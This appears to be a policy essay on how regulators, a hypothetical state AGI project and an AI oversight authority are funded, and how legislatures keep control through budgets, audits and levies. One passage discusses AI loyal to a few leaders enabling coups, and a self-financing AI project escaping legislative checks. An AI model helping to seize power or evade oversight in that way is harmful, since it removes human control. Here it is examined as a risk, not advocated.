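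The Federal Reserve appoints its own inspector general, who also covers the CFPB and can be removed only by a two-thirds vote of the Fed's Board. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, proposed that the president make the appointment instead, arguing that an agency should not choose the person who investigates it. Presidential appointment makes an inspector general more independent of the agency but much less independent of the White House. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general at other agencies in one night. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate them.

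Unusually, the FDIC sets its own budget while Congress votes each year on how much of the deposit insurance fund goes to the agency's inspector general. The FDIC's managers therefore cannot punish an embarrassing report by cutting the inspector's staff. Other self-funded agencies could copy this at almost no cost, though their inspectors would then depend on Congress to pass a budget on time.

GAO has the same weakness because it depends on an annual appropriation. In 2025, while GAO was issuing findings against the administration over impoundment, a House spending bill would have cut its budget almost in half. The final law left GAO's funding unchanged. When Congress replaces an annual vote on a regulator's budget with GAO audits, part of the political risk moves to GAO.

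### What GAO may not examine at the Federal Reserve

The Office of Legal Counsel notes that the Federal Reserve already publishes audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. The long argument over whether to "audit the Fed" is instead about whether GAO should review the Fed's decisions on interest rates.

GAO lost its authority to audit the Federal Reserve in 1933. Congress restored it in 1978 with exceptions that still apply. GAO may not examine dealings with foreign central banks and governments, monetary policy decisions, transactions that the interest rate committee directs, or internal discussions about any of these. Congress wanted GAO to check how the Federal Reserve supervised banks and ran its operations, without second-guessing its interest rates or exposing confidential dealings with other countries.

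The Dodd-Frank Act made a limited exception to this restriction by ordering a one-time audit of the emergency loans made during the financial crisis. GAO reported in July 2011 that the Reserve Banks had awarded 103 contracts worth $659 million to run the loan programs, and that they had awarded eight of the ten largest without competition, mainly because of time pressure. GAO made seven recommendations on contracts, conflicts of interest and record-keeping, which the Federal Reserve agreed would help in a future crisis.

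Many people remember a different number from that report, the total of about $16 trillion in loans that GAO listed. The report was accurate and useful, but politicians and other critics misleadingly presented this total as the size of a secret bailout. It counted every renewal as a new loan, so a bank that borrowed $1 billion overnight and kept renewing the loan for a hundred nights added $100 billion. When GAO adjusted for how long the loans lasted, the total was about $1.1 trillion.

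Dodd-Frank also lets GAO check the controls and collateral behind later lending, but not whether the policy was wise. The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025*, would go further and require a full audit of the Board and the Reserve Banks. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the House version, also titled *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025*, the bill would require GAO to finish within 12 months and would repeal a limit in the present audit law.

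Sen. Rick Scott's *Sens. Rick Scott, Rand Paul Lead Effort to Audit the Fed* (2025) argues that the central bank failed to control inflation, let its balance sheet grow unchecked and is accountable to almost nobody. In Sen. Jim Risch's *Risch, Paul Introduce Bill to Audit the Fed* (2025), Senator Rand Paul says that no institution has more power over the economy and the value of people's savings. Both points have some merit, because voters and appropriations committees can do little about a run of bad interest rate decisions.

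Opponents of GAO reviews of interest-rate decisions worry that Congress could order one immediately after a vote. GAO does most of its work at the request of Congress, so a committee chair who disliked a rate increase could ask for a review the next morning, and the governors would know this when they voted. Supporters reply that GAO cannot change an interest rate and that committees already question the Fed chair in public. That is true, but a series of official reports, each requested by someone who wanted a different decision, would put more pressure on the governors than a hostile hearing.

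Delaying the audits would answer much of the objection. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its rate meetings after about five years, and GAO could review decisions that old without putting pressure on current ones. None of the main bills includes such a delay.

The House passed earlier versions by 327 to 98 in 2012 and by 333 to 92 in 2014. In January 2016 senators voted 53 to 44 in favor of taking up the bill, but the motion needed 60 votes. Paul introduced the present Senate bill in July 2025, and the wtfvote.us page *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* lists committee hearings as its latest action. Thomas Massie sponsored the House bill, the *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025*, which went to the Oversight Committee. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

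### What an audit can change

Auditors do best when they can compare a document with the facts. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act authorized a much larger budget for the SEC but did not provide the money. A week later, the SEC committed to renting about 900,000 square feet of office space in Washington for ten years, at a cost of about $557 million. Its inspector general reported the following May that staff had overestimated the space they needed by more than 300 percent, skipped competitive bidding, and backdated the document meant to justify skipping it.

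In response, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, handed future leasing to the General Services Administration, which manages most federal offices, and two regulators that set their own budgets took over much of the space. The SEC was on an annual budget throughout, and the yearly vote did not prevent the mistake. A good inspector is probably more useful than an appropriations committee against this kind of waste and misuse, because the committee sees total spending and rarely reads individual leases.

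Audits are weaker against bad judgment, and they often come late. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* describes a joint report from April 2010 in which the inspectors general responsible for the OTS and the FDIC criticized the supervision of Washington Mutual. The bank had failed a year and a half earlier. The OTS's own examiners had recorded the problems at the time, but nobody had the power to make the agency act on them.

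GAO could not reopen the examinations that the CFPB had closed. It can sue an agency for records. A judge dismissed its case against Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002, and a 2017 law later strengthened its right to sue. But records would only have given GAO a fuller account of the bureau's choices. An appropriations committee could at least have made the next payment depend on a change of course, a power GAO does not have.

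The FDA's five-year fee renewals come closer than any audit to replacing the power an annual budget gives Congress, because they set a regular date for revising the agency's goals as well as its income. The FDA also needs each year's spending laws to specify its fee amounts, so Congress can block the fees between renewals, but a legislature could adopt the renewals without that yearly step. The renewal deadline can frighten away reviewers, and the companies that pay the fees take part in the negotiations. Congress could reduce the risk of losing reviewers by letting the old fees continue for a year if it missed the deadline, and could reduce the companies' influence by having someone else propose the goals.

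## Could a state AGI project live on its own revenue

A state AGI project, in which the government itself builds and runs the most advanced AI, would have something to sell, unlike a regulator. It could charge companies to use its models, do paid work for other agencies or let its AI trade on financial markets. If the project could keep its earnings and they covered its costs, the legislature could no longer stop it by declining to fund it.

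### Who keeps the earnings

A US government agency normally cannot keep the money it earns. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires an official who receives money for the government "from any source" to deposit it in the Treasury, and the government's lawyers apply this strictly. In *Applicability of the Miscellaneous Receipts Act to an Arbitral Award* (2018), the Department of Justice told a foreign aid agency to hand over the legal costs it had won in an arbitration. GAO has held that even the fees private individuals pay to attend an agency's training courses belong to the Treasury. A government laboratory that earned $10 billion from AI would therefore be unable to spend it until Congress appropriated the money.

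Congress can make exceptions, usually by creating a revolving fund, an account from which an agency spends what its customers pay. Matta told a House subcommittee in *Revolving Funds* (2024) that only a statute can create one. The statute must name the receipts that go into the fund and the purposes they can be spent on. It must also let the agency spend them without a yearly deadline, which gives the agency a standing appropriation that grows with its sales.

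Most revolving funds are supposed to break even over the long run, and many must pay their surplus to the Treasury. The Antideficiency Act also forbids a fund to commit money it only expects to earn, which would be a severe handicap in the AI industry. Anthropic listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. A revolving fund could not sign such contracts unless Congress exempted it or gave it the authority in advance.

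If the project's customers were other agencies, Congress would still control its revenue through their budgets. The project also couldn't build up savings by having those agencies pay early, because, as Matta explains, a fund must generally return any advance it has not earned by the time the customer's appropriation expires.

Congress can give a public body more financial independence. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sells electricity in parts of seven states, takes in about $12 billion a year. It pays for its power system from customers' bills and its own bonds, and it needs no annual appropriation. But Congress caps those bonds at $30 billion and has not raised the cap since 1979.

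### Would the two-year limit on army money apply?

The Constitution's two-year limit on army funding would not apply to a civilian project, such as one in the Energy Department. It is less clear whether the limit would apply to a military project, though government lawyers have maintained since 1904 that it does not cover equipment.

Officials have applied that reading to a revolving fund. The Lend-Lease bill of 1941 would let the government sell or lease weapons to its allies and spend the proceeds on more weapons. In its report, the House committee called this arrangement customary and valid, reasoning that the two-year limit did not apply to military equipment. GAO (1973) quoted the report in a letter to a congressman worried about long-lasting military funding, and added that it would not question the constitutionality of laws Congress had passed.

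According to Just Security, Republican members disagreed with the committee, calling the fund unconstitutional in a minority report, and won an amendment that ended the relevant powers after two years. The closest precedent for a military AI project funded by its own sales was therefore temporary.

On the official reading, chips and data centers look like equipment, while engineers' salaries look like support for an army. Electricity could count as either. The limit would then cover less and less of the project as AI took over the engineers' work, and it might hardly apply to an army made up largely of machines, which is close to the opposite of what the framers wanted. A court might not accept this reading, since Justice Thomas repeated Hamilton's strict view of the limit in the 2024 CFPB ruling, as Lawfare points out. But the CFPB case did not involve an army, and someone would first need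 standing to sue.

### When sales would cover the costs

Until Anthropic's share-offering documents appeared in 2026, outsiders could not compare a leading AI company's revenue with its expenses using real accounts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The expenses included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program.

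Anthropic spends much less on serving customers than on research for future models. In the first half of the year, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for that research, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Suppose a state project has yearly revenue *R*, spends a share *s* of it on serving customers, and has other yearly costs *F* that do not depend on sales. It breaks even when *R* = *F* ÷ (1 − *s*). If revenue is lower than that, savings of *S* last *S* ÷ (*F* − (1 − *s*)*R*) years. Anthropic's third-quarter costs, excluding the donation charge and multiplied by four, come to about $62 billion a year. About $10 billion of that goes on serving customers, so *F* is $52 billion and a project with these costs would break even at revenue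 of $61 billion.

The table gives the project $100 billion in savings and assumes that the legislature has stopped paying.

| Billions of dollars a year | Revenue | Costs | Shortfall | How long the savings last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's third-quarter pace | 68 | 62 | None | Indefinitely |
| Half the sales | 34 | 57 | 23 | 4.3 years |
| No sales | 0 | 52 | 52 | 1.9 years |
| No sales, and no computing for new models | 0 | 16 | 16 | About 6 years |

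Savings of $100 billion are plausible. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale brought in more than $100 billion.

Anthropic's example probably makes a state project look easier to fund in one respect, because Anthropic has mostly rented its computers. It spent just $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, a figure that surprised Tully (2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). A government that wanted its own data centers for secrecy would have to pay for them years before they earned anything. On the other hand, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead.

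OpenAI doesn't expect its revenue to cover its spending in 2026 or 2027. It forecasts that it will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 on revenue of $35 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027 even if revenue triples to about $105 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). This implies spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the original report, says spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year.

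Rising costs matter as much as a lack of sales. If the project's fixed costs doubled every year, $100 billion in savings would last about 1.2 years without sales, instead of 1.9. To stay at the frontier, the project would therefore soon need more money from the legislature, unless its sales grew as fast as its costs.

But the project could also stop trying to keep up with its rivals. Without the cost of computing for new models, the project in the example breaks even on sales of only about $19 billion a year. Customers would leave as rivals improved, and Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can already leave with little or no notice. Still, a government that mainly wanted to keep using a powerful system at home, say for surveillance, might not care much about falling behind on sales. If the legislature refused to pay, the project would have to stop developing new models long before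 it had to shut down the current one.

Trading on financial markets looks less promising as the main source of income. Jane Street, one of the most profitable trading firms in the world, made about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024. A state project that matched it would cover about two-fifths of the $52 billion. A project with better AI might earn more, but other traders would have good AI too, and large trades move prices against the trader.

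Foreign sales would be another weak point. A German carmaker that sends its designs to Anthropic's models today might hesitate to send them to the US government.

### Spies and armies with their own income

The American precedent is small and illegal. In October 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Reagan's National Security Council staff found the money elsewhere. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million, and a private network run for Oliver North, a member of that staff, sold American missiles to Iran at a markup. The congressional committees that investigated calculated that the sales produced a $16.1 million surplus, about $3.8 million of which reached the Contras.

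North testified that the CIA's director, William Casey, had wanted a permanent, self-financing organization that could run covert operations without appropriated money. The fear is that a state AGI project could likewise operate without appropriated money. North's operation involved far smaller sums, yet the budget process did not catch it in the roughly two years before a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales.

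A 1991 law lets the Defense Department run businesses as cover for intelligence work, but the businesses may spend their income only on their own necessary expenses and must pay the rest into the Treasury.

Chile had a similar arrangement, but it was legal and much larger. A 1958 law gave the armed forces part of the taxes on copper companies, and in 1976 the military government changed this to 10 percent of the export revenue of the state copper company, Codelco, with a guaranteed minimum. The law's text was secret until 2016. The money was reserved for weapons and passed $1 billion a year during the copper boom of the 2000s. Civilian governments returned in 1990 but repealed the law only in 2019, after a scandal over army officers embezzling some of the money.

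China's army had the most varied income. From the 1980s the government encouraged it to go into business to make up for small budgets, and by the early 1990s it had perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 companies, including hotels, drug manufacturers and an airline. Some units also smuggled cars and oil. In July 1998 President Jiang Zemin ordered the army to give up its businesses. The official defense budget rose by about 15 percent the next year, from 93.5 billion to 107.7 billion yuan, partly to replace the army's lost income.

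Jiang could end the military's outside income because the Communist Party appointed the commanders and was willing to compensate them. Chile's elected politicians had less control over appointments and money, at least at first, and had to wait 29 years to do the same. Outside income appears hardest to remove when a law protects it and its recipients are powerful. A profitable AI project inside a defense ministry would meet both conditions.

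### Recent American deals

The Trump administration has found several unusual ways to bring in money or property. In August 2025 it bought almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that Congress had already provided under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing, and a related defense program. The CHIPS Act does not mention buying shares, but the government relied on a provision that lets the Commerce Department use flexible agreements. Intel agreed to the deal, so it is unclear who could challenge it in court.

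The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licenses. This arrangement had serious legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars fees for export licenses. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a charge on exporters that the government had called a user fee. In December 2025 Trump announced a 25 percent share of revenue from a more powerful Nvidia chip, and in January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of some advanced chips, including chips bound for other countries. A tariff on imports has a firmer legal basis than a charge on exports, though a court might still question whether this one is in effect an export tax.

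During the 2025 shutdown, a private donor gave the Defense Department $130 million toward soldiers' pay, or about $100 for each person on active duty.

None of this gives the executive a fund of its own. Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, as would the proceeds from selling Intel shares unless a law provided otherwise. Even if the government collected 25 percent on $10 billion of chip sales, the $2.5 billion would pay for less than three weeks of the example project's fixed costs. But the deals do show that an administration can obtain assets and payments first and leave those who object to find someone with the right to sue.

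### Rulers who need no taxpayers

Political scientists have generalized from cases like Charles I and his ship money. They argue that rulers who depend on taxes must bargain with taxpayers, often by accepting a parliament, while rulers with oil revenue can avoid that bargain. A 2001 study by Michael Ross, covering 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic than others with similar incomes.

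Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that oil states neglect schools and courts because their money comes from wells and not from productive citizens. If AI does most of the valuable work, every government and large company could end up with the same weak incentive to look after people. They don't treat this as inevitable, since Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic.

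An oil-rich ruler still needs people willing to serve as soldiers, police and tax collectors. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this need has been a major protection against the seizure of power, and that AI loyal to a few leaders could remove it. The same change would make it less effective for a legislature to withhold money. A government shutdown works largely because employees stop coming to work, or resent working unpaid, whereas an AI system in a government-owned data center requires no rent and will keep running as long as it has electricity.

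The evidence from oil is less settled than these arguments imply. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study of up to 168 countries, with data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew, and some of their results showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Earlier research had mostly compared different countries at the same time, which Haber and Menaldo objected to. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and a weak dictatorship may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, and also compared oil producers with resource-poor neighbors.

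Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s, which is hard to see when the whole period is studied together. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and after that Haber and Menaldo's own data do show oil harming democracy. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to companies, which a government can only tax, or to a project the government owns. Haber and Menaldo's work is still a good reason to doubt that the money alone would be enough to undermine a democracy. Oil seems to have helped autocrats stay in power more than it has overturned established democracies.

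The example project's revenue is also small compared with the federal government's, which is more than $5 trillion a year, about 75 times as much. Kuwait gets most of its budget from oil, whereas an AI project as successful as Anthropic would supply little more than 1 percent of America's. The project might not depend on the appropriations committees, but the president would still need taxpayers to fund everything else. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, and at that rate it would pass $5 trillion a year in under three years. Such growth could hardly last, because customers would have to find the money, but the comparison with Kuwait may eventually become more realistic.

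### What the legislature could still do

Congress could repeal the law that lets the project keep its revenue, but a president who valued the project would veto the repeal, and the project's customers and suppliers would lobby against it.

Borrowing gives Congress better leverage, because a project most needs to borrow before it has much income. A federal agency cannot issue bonds or sell shares without a statute. Even if Congress allowed it to sell shares, investors might not replace Congress as a check. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that gives a company owned by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust will choose most of the directors. Public investors therefore get very little control.

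Chips constrain a frontier project because it has to keep buying them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Those companies want payment, so the constraint mainly affects a project that is short of cash. The president can also ease it, since the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. But most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, so this is one of the few ways Congress could weaken a self-financing project by doing nothing.

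Electricity is cheap compared with chips. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $600 million at $70 each. Cutting the project's power budget would achieve little, but refusing to connect it to the grid could stop it. Utilities and state regulators control much of the connection process, so states have more control here than Congress does. A project on a military base with its own gas turbines might avoid both the utilities and the state regulators.

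Criminal law is the weakest of these tools while a friendly administration is in office. An official who knowingly breaks the Antideficiency Act can go to prison for up to two years, but prosecutors answer to the president, and nobody appears ever to have been convicted under the act. After the Iran-Contra affair, courts overturned the convictions of Oliver North and his superior John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people. Prosecution is a greater threat to an official who expects the other party to win the next election and has not been promised a pardon.

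Most of these levers are strong at first but weaken as the project starts to earn revenue, so Congress would have to set its terms when it first pays for the data centers. The most useful term would probably be an expiration date on the right to keep revenue, like the one Republicans obtained for Lend-Lease. The project would then have to win a vote in Congress every two years to keep spending its earnings, and a president could not protect it with a veto.

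## How an authority that oversees AI could be funded

An authority that inspects AI companies has no models of its own to rent out, so it needs outside funding. At present, this nearly always comes from taxpayers through a ministry's budget. New York will try a different funding method from January 2027, and the European Union already charges large internet platforms for supervising them.

### What governments spend now

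The American body that tests new AI models is a small division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026. The center received $10 million of that, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding of NIST's AI work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $10 million on computing for research every four and a half hours.

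The White House also wants the center to have more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current budget at $11 million and the president's request for 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have drafted a bill that would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But an authorization only permits Congress to appropriate money later, and Congress may not do so, as the SEC found after 2010.

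The center has had bigger problems than money. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began to ask why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information).

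The White House asked Congress to more than double the center's budget in the same year it took closer control of the staff. Some people think being near the president could bring the center more prominence and money. They may be right, but an inspector funded that way has a reason not to embarrass the president.

Britain's AI Security Institute is about eight times as large. The science ministry that runs it, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. With inflation of 2 percent a year, the last £60 million would buy about 6 percent less than the first. The ministry calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from work that does not deliver, so the plan helps the institute hire but does not bind the next minister. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million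 for the institute.

The same package included £100 million for a separate biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A government that accepts such gifts may find it awkward to be strict with the companies that give them, even though the laboratory is not a regulator and the credits cost the companies less than their face value.

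The EU's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models. It is part of the European Commission and has no income of its own. Its money comes from the general EU budget, which the European Parliament and the member governments approve every year within seven-year spending ceilings. Developers do not pay a supervisory fee under the EU's AI Act.

### New York's charge on developers

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges AI companies and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive their risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

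The charge applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The department must divide the whole cost of administering the law among them in "pro rata shares". A company may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state unless it pays its share.

The law doesn't specify what the developers' shares should be proportional to. The office will presumably have to choose a measure in its rules, such as revenue, users or computing power. The law also sets no ceiling on the total. The office will still depend on the legislature, because New York's constitution forbids spending from any state fund without an appropriation, which lapses after two years. The legislature can therefore refuse to let the office spend the money that developers pay.

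### Europe's fee on large platforms

The nearest working model is the fee that the European Commission charges under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online content. The Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the fee makes their owners pay for that supervision. Euronews (2025) reported that the charges came to €58.2 million in 2024. The European Commission (2023) explains that the fees are "assigned revenue", which in EU budget law means income reserved for a particular purpose.

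The European Commission's formula starts with the estimated cost of next year's supervision, *C*, and divides it by the number of services, *N*. It then adjusts the result for each service's users, *u*, compared with the average, *ū*:

fee = (*C* ÷ *N*) × (*u* ÷ *ū*)

Each service pays according to its share of all users, or less if it came under supervision partway through the year. Suppose that supervision costs €60 million and that 24 services have an average of 100 million users each. A service with 100 million users owes the basic amount of €2.5 million, and one with 300 million owes €7.5 million. But no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit. If the larger service's owner made a profit of €10 billion, the fee falls to €5 million, and if the owner made a loss, the fee is zero.

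Meta and TikTok challenged the fee for 2023 in court, and on September 10, 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The judges accepted that the Commission could use one common method for counting users. But they ruled that it should have adopted the method through a delegated act, not in its decisions on individual companies, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament or the member governments can block, so the ruling gave elected politicians some control over how the Commission divides the bill.

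Meta and TikTok did not get their money back. The court found no error in their duty to pay, and it kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the European Commission could correct its procedure (Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025)). This was a sensible way to protect a regulator's income from a procedural mistake.

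By March 2026 Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat had all filed new lawsuits against the fee, some of them over the use of a whole group's profit to calculate it, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the right way to count users was still unclear in August. Companies can contest the formula even if they cannot cut the regulator's budget, so an AI levy should be based on a number that already appears in audited accounts.

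The authority should not copy the European ceiling on fees, which is based on profit. Meta complained in 2024 that loss-making platforms pay nothing and the others have to cover their share. This would be a much bigger problem among AI developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI both spend more than they earn. A ceiling based on profit could therefore exempt two of the companies that most need inspecting. A ceiling based on revenue would avoid this.

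### A levy with five payers

For example, an authority with a $100 million budget, the amount in the American draft bill, could split the cost among five developers in proportion to their revenue from AI.

| Developer | Revenue | Levy | Levy after A has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 billion | $40 million | None |
| B | $60 billion | $30 million | $50 million |
| C | $30 billion | $15 million | $25 million |
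| D | $20 billion | $10 million | $16.7 million |
| E | $10 billion | $5 million | $8.3 million |
| **Total** | **$200 billion** | **$100 million** | **$100 million** |

The rate is 0.05 percent of revenue, too little for any developer to notice. But developer A pays 40 percent of the authority's budget, so losing A would leave a large gap. By comparison, Washington Mutual never paid more than 15 percent of its regulator's budget.

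The last column assumes a rule like New York's, under which the payers always cover the full cost. When A leaves, the other four pay two-thirds more, and B supplies half the budget. If the law fixed the rate instead, the authority's income would drop to $60 million and it would have to lay off much of its staff. If A bought B, there would be no shortfall, but the combined company would pay 70 percent of the budget.

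A is unlikely to leave a large market to save $40 million, but it might leave, or threaten to, because of a strict rule. It might also go bankrupt, which would give the authority extra work because somebody would have to keep A's models out of the wrong hands. Savings of $80 million would replace A's payments for two years, but a 10 percent surcharge on everyone's levy would take eight years to raise that much.

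The most awkward case is when the authority's own decisions reduce its funding. If it stopped company A from selling a dangerous model, A's revenue would fall, and so would A's next payment to the authority. A legislature could weaken this link by basing payments on average revenue over the previous three years, and by making companies pay for two years after they stop selling.

### Who wants the companies to pay

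Supporters of an industry levy can argue that the companies create the risk, that they can easily afford to pay for inspectors, and that the money would grow with the industry. California considered charging AI developers before New York did. An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have let a new state office collect fees from developers, though the office would have needed the legislature's approval to spend them. Amendments removed the office, and the governor vetoed the bill.

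In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and proposed that AI companies buy oversight from competing private regulators. The government would set the results that these regulators must achieve and license those able to achieve them. Competition might attract experts whom a ministry cannot afford, but a developer could also choose the most lenient regulator, as American lenders sometimes did. The government would still need some well-paid inspectors of its own to tell when a private regulator is too lenient.

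The Trump administration is considering a version with even less public control. The director of national intelligence may let leading developers set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Members' dues usually fund such bodies, including the one that polices American stockbrokers.

Most other American proposals rely on public money. Trahan and Obernolte's draft would authorize appropriations, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal center more money and support. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January that the center could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported. The case for public money is that everyone benefits from preventing a disaster, and that inspectors should not depend on the companies they inspect for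 money. Even Europe has not made its platform fee the general rule, and the Commission has no plans for one under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

### Five designs compared

Owners of AI data centers could also pay a levy on computing power, set according to each center's capacity, whoever used the chips. In a country with 20 gigawatts of such data centers, owners would pay $5 million per gigawatt to fund a $100 million budget, which is less than 1 percent of their electricity bill. If a developer failed, somebody else would probably rent its chips and the income would continue. A charge on each training run would be less steady, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Some of the biggest owners, such as Google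 and Microsoft, also develop models, so the authority would still depend partly on large payers.

The last design would fund the authority with a share of a state AGI project's revenue, so the authority would get more money whenever the project it inspects sold more. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

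| Design | Who sets the amount | Who pays | Who can stop the money | Who checks the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, every year | Taxpayers | Either chamber, by doing nothing; the executive, by withholding it | Appropriations committees and auditors |
| Multi-year grant | The government or legislature, every few years | Taxpayers | A government that revises the plan | Auditors, and legislators at renewal |
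| Levy on developers | The authority, up to any legal cap | A handful of AI companies | A large payer that leaves or fails; an agency head who does not collect | Auditors, and the companies that pay |
| Levy on computing power | The authority, up to any legal cap | Owners of data centers | An agency head who does not collect; owners who build abroad | Auditors, and the owners who pay |
| Share of a state project's revenue | A percentage in law | The project's customers | The project's managers and the executive above them | Auditors, if secrecy rules let them in |

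The two levies belong in this table only if a standing appropriation lets the authority spend what it collects. Without a standing appropriation, as in New York, the legislature can withhold that money too.

### Which design suits which danger

Either levy protects the authority from a hostile legislature better than an annual appropriation does, because the money continues even if the legislature does nothing. The levy on computing power is safer because it does not depend on a few developers. A multi-year grant helps only until the authority has to bargain for the next one. An independent commission like Germany's could propose the amount, provided its figure took effect automatically.

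An authority is harder to protect from a hostile executive through its funding. The executive could appoint someone who declines to collect a levy, as happened with the CFPB's funding, or take over the staff. An annual appropriation may be the best choice if the legislature supports the authority. Congress could add a rider that forbids the Commerce Department to spend money on moving the center's officials to the White House. It could not so easily restrict the spending of a body funded by fees.

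If dominant firms are the main danger, a levy on developers is the worst of the first four designs, and taxpayers' money is the best. Developers could still bear the cost if the authority passed their fees to the Treasury, as the Federal Reserve does, and drew its own budget from a standing appropriation with a cap and a minimum. Taxpayers would then carry the risk that a developer fails, which they can bear far more easily than a small agency can.

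In the United States, the legislature does not look like the most urgent of these dangers. Members of both parties have proposed increasing the federal center's budget tenfold, while the White House has moved to direct the center's staff and has left much of the safety work to AI companies.
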